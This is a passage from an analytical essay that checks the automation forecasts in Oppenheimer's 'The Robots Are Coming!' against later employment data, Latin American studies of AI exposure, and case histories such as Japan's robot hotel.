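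Other parts of the reappraisal are now out of date. In *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*, Frey and Osborne (2023) argued that generative AI was "not yet an automation technology" because it needed a person to prompt it and check the results. They also doubted that larger models would bring much more progress. They were writing about GPT-4, and AI agents can now complete long tasks with far less supervision.

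### Why the figure does not transfer to Latin America

Frey and Osborne's estimate depends on the mix of jobs in the United States, which differs from the mix in Mexico or Peru. Wages also differ, and Frey and Osborne note that employers may not adopt labour-saving machines where wages are low. They say this helps to explain why cotton spinning was mechanized first in high-wage Britain. Oppenheimer's figures on the falling price of robots suggest that this barrier is weakening, though it still exists.

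Informal work, meaning jobs without contracts or social protection, is also far more common. In *Labour automation and challenges in labour inclusion in Latin America*, a 2024 study for the United Nations economic commission for the region, Espíndola and Suárez cite informality rates of close to 60 percent for young people and about 47 percent for adults. Very small informal businesses are less likely to invest in expensive machines. But their workers usually have no employer to retrain them and no unemployment insurance, so those who lose their work may suffer more.

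Espíndola and Suárez therefore rebuilt the Oxford method with regional data. They kept the 70 expert labels but measured skills with surveys of workers in Chile, Ecuador, Mexico and Peru, and applied the results to 14 countries. They also dropped manual dexterity as an obstacle to automation, because AI experts surveyed in 2022 thought machines could already do much of that work. They describe an earlier study of Chile alone in which, as in the invented example, the share of workers at high risk was far from the average risk. It found an average automation probability of 42 percent but put only 17 percent of workers at high risk.

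More recent research measures exposure to generative AI, which means how far the technology could do or assist with the tasks in a job. Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, a joint paper of the World Bank and the International Labour Organization (ILO), estimated that 30 to 40 percent of employment in Latin America and the Caribbean is exposed in some way. They divided it into three groups:

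| Type of exposure | Share of employment | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 2 to 5 percent | AI could do most of the work |
| Augmentation | 8 to 12 percent | AI could make the worker more productive |
| "The big unknown" | 14 to 21 percent | Could become either, depending on how the technology develops |

The total includes people whom AI might help, so the automation row is the closer Latin American counterpart to the 47 percent. That row still leaves out industrial robots and driverless vehicles, which were a large part of what Frey and Osborne had in mind. The World Bank's *Generative AI and Jobs in Latin America and the Caribbean*, a summary of the same research, gives slightly different ranges of 26 to 38 percent for total exposure and 8 to 14 percent for augmentation.

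According to the World Bank summary, poor access to technology does not protect workers in the region, because most people in the jobs that AI could automate already use computers at work. The lack of access mainly hurts those whom AI could help. It holds back about 17 million jobs, nearly half of those that AI could make more productive.

Ciaschi, Falcone and colleagues applied four measures of AI exposure to 14 countries in *The Potential Distributive Impact of AI-driven Labor Changes in Latin America*, which the Inter-American Development Bank published in August 2025. They found higher risks for women and for younger, better educated and formally employed workers. Frey and Osborne, by contrast, found in 2013 that the least educated workers were most at risk. In the 2025 study's simulations, inequality and poverty rose only moderately when AI displaced workers and governments did nothing.

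The newest global estimates also cast doubt on the assumption that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. In a background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found that workers in developing countries do substantially fewer of the analytical tasks that generative AI is best at, even in occupations that appear highly exposed. An accountant in Lima may spend the day quite differently from one in Chicago, so applying a US score to both would overstate the exposure in Peru. Lower exposure does not guarantee an easier transition, however. In announcing the paper, which covers 135 countries, the ILO warned that disruption in developing economies may arrive before the productivity gains.

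*Voices of change* (2026) draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, managers, unions and business associations in Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Argentina and Costa Rica. It focuses on call centres, design, journalism and software, where exposure is high. It found that adoption was still limited, but generative AI was already changing people's tasks, the skills they needed and how much work employers expected from them.

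## Which predictions have held up

Many of the forecasts in *The Robots Are Coming!* came from people Oppenheimer had interviewed or read, so a wrong one is not always his mistake. Several of the forecasts that give a date appear in Lifeclub's *The Robots Are Coming! Summary and Review*, a condensed version of the book that seldom names the original forecaster. The table marks these forecasts as "unclear".

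| Prediction | Whose | Due | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots will replace waiters and many chefs | Oppenheimer, after talking to Frey and Osborne | "Very soon" | Failed so far |
| Driverless cars will be on the streets and shake the world economy | Oppenheimer | "Very soon"; early 2020s for the economy | Mixed |
| A third of US trucks could be automated | Unclear | 2025 | Failed |
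| Up to half of bank branches in rich countries could close | Unclear | About 2028 | Mixed |
| Software will transform law and medicine | Partly the investor Vinod Khosla | Early 2030s for law | Too early |
| Care, data and security jobs will be in demand | Oppenheimer | None given | Mostly held up |
| Latin America will suffer more than some richer countries | Oppenheimer | None given | Too early |
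| Two decades of upheaval, then a better world | Oppenheimer | Late 2030s | Too early |

AI has advanced faster than the book led readers to expect. In Lifeclub's account, AI was "far away" from being able to write long news stories and analytical articles. As of December 2026, the leading models do both. They also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics.

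Employers have to adopt the technology before it can eliminate jobs. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

### The robot hotel

In Japan, Oppenheimer booked a room with the Henn na chain, which advertised its hotels as the first in the world run by robots. According to the education ministry's summary, he had read that the receptionists, porters and food service were fully automated, and he wanted to try it.

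In January 2019, three months before the English edition came out, the chain's Nagasaki hotel got rid of more than half of its 243 robots. The Week's *Japanese robot hotel pulls plug on droid staff*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that guests found the robots irritating and that the robots often "created work rather than reduced it". One guest woke every few hours because the in-room assistant kept asking him to repeat his request. Hotel Management's *Japan's Henn na Hotel fires half its robot workforce* (2019) adds that the robots had not reduced costs or human employees' workload.

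Best Practice AI, a site that collects business uses of AI, reports that the dinosaur and humanoid receptionists could not answer questions about local attractions or how to get to the airport, and that a person had to stand by whenever a guest registered a passport. It also reports that the luggage carriers could not reach every room and broke down when wet. Tatsuya Fukuda, who oversaw the chain's development for its owner, the travel company HIS, said it was bringing back human staff to maintain service standards.

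Current AI could easily deal with some of these problems. A chatbot can explain how to get to an airport and understand most accents, but it cannot carry a suitcase through the rain.

Restaurants have changed less than Oppenheimer expected. Ordering screens have spread through fast-food chains, as he predicted, but most kitchens still rely on people. Zume Pizza, whose robots had halved its labour costs according to Lifeclub, stopped making pizza in 2020.

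### Drivers

Oppenheimer was right that driverless cars would reach the streets, though "very soon" was optimistic. By 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company and one of the companies he named as testing the technology, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. But he expected driverless cars to start disrupting the world economy in the early 2020s, when they operated in only a few places.

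Lifeclub's summary shows how forecasters could become overconfident. The rate at which engineers had to override self-driving cars in tests fell from 0.5 percent in 2015 to 0.2 percent in 2016, and Lifeclub expects it to reach zero by the mid-2020s. This forecast extrapolates from only two data points and doesn't account for the likelihood that the last errors, which come from rare situations, will be the hardest to remove.

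The forecast for trucks was much less accurate. Lifeclub reports that a third of American trucks could be automated by 2025, at first only on highways, and that this would put many of the country's 3.5 million truck drivers out of work. Uber, which had paid about $700 million for the self-driving truck company Otto, closed its truck programme in 2018. Another company, Aurora, began hauling freight in Texas without drivers in 2025, but with only a handful of trucks. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted just under 2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2018 and about 2.2 million in 2024.

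Oppenheimer also repeats Elon Musk's prediction that within 20 years driving a car will be as old-fashioned as riding a horse. That deadline is about a decade away.

### Bank branches and tellers

Oppenheimer met a robot receptionist at the Mizuho bank in Tokyo, but he correctly predicted that online banking, the decline of cash and banks without branches would hurt bank workers more than such machines would.

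Bank branches have closed at different rates in different countries. Lifeclub reports that up to half of the bank branches in the developed world, and their employees, could be gone within a decade. In the United States, the number of branches fell by only a little over a tenth between 2018 and 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In Britain, according to the consumer group Which?, well over half of the branches open in 2015 had closed by 2025.

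US bank teller jobs have disappeared faster than branches. BLS counted about 470,000 tellers in 2018 and about 350,000 in 2023, a fall of about a quarter. This weakens an argument Oppenheimer reports from techno-optimists, who pointed out that cash machines had not wiped out tellers in the 1980s because tellers moved on to selling loans and dealing with customers. That was true for decades, until customers could do most of their banking by phone.

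### Law, medicine and journalism

According to Lifeclub, the book predicts that two in three US lawyers could lose their jobs or see them "radically changed" within 15 years. This forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because even using AI to draft contracts might count as a radical change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 824,000 lawyers in 2018 and about 865,000 in 2024, so there is no sign yet of the predicted job losses.

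Ross, the legal research program that Oppenheimer presents as a robot lawyer, has fared worse than human lawyers. Its maker closed in 2021 while fighting a copyright lawsuit from the owner of Westlaw, a legal database. In September 2026 a US appeals court ruled that the company's use of Westlaw's case summaries was not fair use, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). General-purpose AI models can now do much of what Ross was built to do.

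Another of his legal examples has held up better. In 2016, the law firm DLA Piper began using software to analyse contracts and propose corrections, work that newly hired lawyers had done. Economists now look first at entry-level work of this kind for signs of AI's effect on jobs.

Oppenheimer relied on other people's forecasts for medicine. Khosla thought machines could take over 80 percent of doctors' tasks, which Oppenheimer distinguished from 80 percent of doctors losing their jobs. Daniel Kraft of Singularity University told him that dermatology and radiology would be the specialties most affected. In an early example from dermatology, Utah began a pilot in October 2026 in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients,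 and supervision then loosens in stages. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, so the pilot is still far from Khosla's 80 percent.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize, doubts that experienced professionals will lose their jobs to AI in the next ten years. Oppenheimer reported his reasoning in *AI may cause a college graduate job crisis*, a Miami Herald column from May 2025. Acemoglu told him that doctors learn from a patient's body language and from how the body reacts to touch, and that this knowledge would be hard for AI to replicate. This argument is stronger for doctors who examine patients than for radiologists, who mostly work from images.

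When Oppenheimer wrote, the number of US journalists had fallen by 38 percent in a decade, from 66,000 to 41,000, mostly because the internet gave readers free news. The Washington Post's software, Heliograf, covered about 500 local races in the 2016 elections by filling in templates journalists had written. Oppenheimer expected programs like it to write the dull stories and leave reporters free for more ambitious ones. Now that AI can write the ambitious ones too, reporters' main advantage is that they can go out and find things nobody has published.

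### The jobs of the future

The New York Journal of Books reviewer describes the epilogue as a list of the ten most robot-proof jobs of the near future. Official statistics cover several of the jobs the book recommends.

Oppenheimer was right that care work and information security would grow. Care work has added more jobs, with BLS counting about 3.3 million home health and personal care aides in 2018 and 4.3 million in 2024. The number of information security analysts rose from about 112,000 to 183,000. However, an ageing population would have increased the demand for care with or without robots, and many care jobs are badly paid.

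Of the careers Oppenheimer recommends, programming is the doubtful one. The number of people BLS classes as computer programmers fell by about half between 2018 and 2024, from 250,000 to 121,000. The decline began before generative AI and partly reflects a change in job titles, since BLS counts the much larger group of software developers separately. Even so, a student who chose programming in 2018 because it seemed safe from automation was entering one of the fields where AI would improve fastest. Data science has done better, and BLS expects it to be among the fastest-growing occupations of the next decade.

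Oppenheimer's prediction that entertainment would grow is harder to judge. Benjamin Pring, who ran a research centre on the future of work for the consultancy Cognizant, told him there were already far too many bands for most to earn a living. Oppenheimer thought this view was too focused on technology. But software can now produce songs and pictures in seconds, which adds to the oversupply that worried Pring.

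Oppenheimer also repeats an estimate, found through the World Economic Forum, that 75 to 80 percent of workers in industrialized countries will be independent or temporary by 2030. He uses it to argue that most people will have to manage themselves like small businesses. In July 2023, independent contractors made up 7.4 percent of US workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even allowing for temporary staff and people with second jobs, the estimate has almost no chance of coming true.

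### Latin America

Oppenheimer told Americas Quarterly that Mexico and its neighbours would be "much more negatively affected" by automation than some richer nations, citing, among other evidence, their low number of robots per worker. Mexico had far fewer than China, though the magazine's wording reversed the comparison, and Argentina and Brazil had less than a third of China's rate.

The gap has probably widened. Factories in China installed about 276,000 industrial robots in 2023, and factories in Mexico installed fewer than 6,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China has many more factory workers than Mexico, but far fewer than 46 times as many. Lifeclub's summary of the book includes a projection that China would have 726,000 industrial robots by 2019. The federation counted about 783,000, so this is one of the book's few forecasts for a specific year that proved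 too low.

A country with few robots loses few jobs to them directly. The danger for Mexico would come through trade, if automated factories elsewhere undercut Mexican ones or if American companies used cheap robots to move production back to the United States. Neither has happened on a large scale. In 2023 Mexico overtook China as the largest source of US goods imports, helped by American tariffs on Chinese products.

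Oppenheimer's prediction that automation will hurt Latin America more than richer countries shows little sign of coming true so far. Mexico's unemployment rate, at around 3 percent, is lower than that of the United States, but it is a poor measure of hardship because people without unemployment insurance can rarely afford to stay out of work and take informal jobs instead. World Bank and ILO research found few jobs in the region that AI could largely automate, and adoption was still limited in 2026. The region could still suffer more in the end because its governments have less money to support people who lose their work.

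### Short-term upheaval and long-term gains

Near the end of the book, Oppenheimer predicts that the social upheaval will last about two decades and mainly affect the less educated. He writes that only people with the best academic credentials or special skills will get the new jobs, and that few supermarket cashiers, waiters and taxi drivers will be able to retrain as data analysts or video game programmers.

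The US job market has weakened. The country added only 181,000 jobs in 2025, down from 1.46 million in 2024, and lost 92,000 in February 2026, according to *AI could cause a Jobs Armageddon. We can't let it happen* (McNerney, 2026). Jerry McNerney, a California state senator campaigning on the issue, acknowledges that many economists partly blame tariffs, immigration policy and high interest rates. Ben Casselman reports in the New York Times article *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that economists don't think AI has disrupted the labour market yet but are increasingly convinced that it will.

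Oppenheimer's warning to watch pay as well as unemployment seems to have held up better. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. A smaller share doesn't mean that wages are falling, since the economy is growing, and AI is only one possible cause of the decline. But a shrinking share is what one would expect if the gains from automation were going mainly to company owners.

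The clearest evidence of harm concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used US records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The study controlled for shocks to whole companies, such as a fall in sales, so a general slump among technology firms cannot easily explain the result. *El impacto de la IA generativa en el trabajo y la educación* (Cabrales, 2026) also concludes that AI favours senior staff and may make it harder for junior workers to get hired, though Cabrales thinks AI is reorganizing tasks more than eliminating jobs.

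Oppenheimer expected education to protect people, yet many of these young workers have degrees. He foresaw the disruption but was largely wrong about whom it would affect first. If AI agents keep improving at office work while robots still have trouble with physical tasks such as handling wet luggage, waiters' jobs may be safer than those of junior analysts.

### How Oppenheimer changed his mind

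Oppenheimer was still optimistic a year after ChatGPT appeared. In late 2023, he spoke about *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* to a thousand young people at the Guadalajara book fair and urged them to be more optimistic and more tolerant of failure, according to Universidad de Guadalajara's *De nada sirve que trabajemos toda la vida si este trabajo no* (2023).

In his May 2025 Miami Herald column, Oppenheimer described himself as "less optimistic than I used to be". He recalled that when he wrote the book, he tended to believe the technology industry's "mantra" that new technology always creates more jobs than it destroys. He added, "But now? I'm not so sure." However, he had written in the book's prologue that there was no guarantee of this. The mantra is closer to what he told Americas Quarterly, so in the column he returned to the doubt he had expressed in the book, after sounding more confident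 in interviews.

Oppenheimer worried about an approaching "college graduate unemployment crisis" because entry-level office work is the easiest to hand to AI. His figures don't show one. He writes that unemployment among US graduates had risen by 30 percent since September 2022, from 2 to 2.6 percent, while unemployment in the general population had risen by 18 percent, from 3.4 to 4 percent. Both rates rose by 0.6 percentage points, and the graduates' increase looks larger only because they started from a lower rate. The graduate figure also covers all ages. The payroll study, which came out three months later, supports his concern much better.

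In the book, Oppenheimer uses the cart drivers who protested against Henry Ford's cars as an example of pessimists being wrong. He returns to Ford in the column, where he writes that the assembly line created whole industries to build roads, bridges and tyres, whereas a supermarket cashier's job "usually just disappears" when a machine replaces it. But he counts the indirect jobs that Ford's assembly line created and leaves out any that supermarket automation might create.

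Acemoglu told him that he was worried about young people too. He advised them to stay flexible and become excellent at something specialized, so that they are "a potential partner for AI, not a target". He partly blamed the small group of technology leaders who build AI to help companies cut staff when they could design it to make workers more productive. The book, by contrast, mostly presents automation as something outside people's control that they have to adapt to.

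In the column, Oppenheimer advises schools and universities to teach students to use AI as a working tool, so that new graduates can get jobs that used to require two or three years' experience. That could help the first graduates who learn to do it. Once most graduates can use AI this way, they will compete for those jobs with one another and with people who already have the experience.
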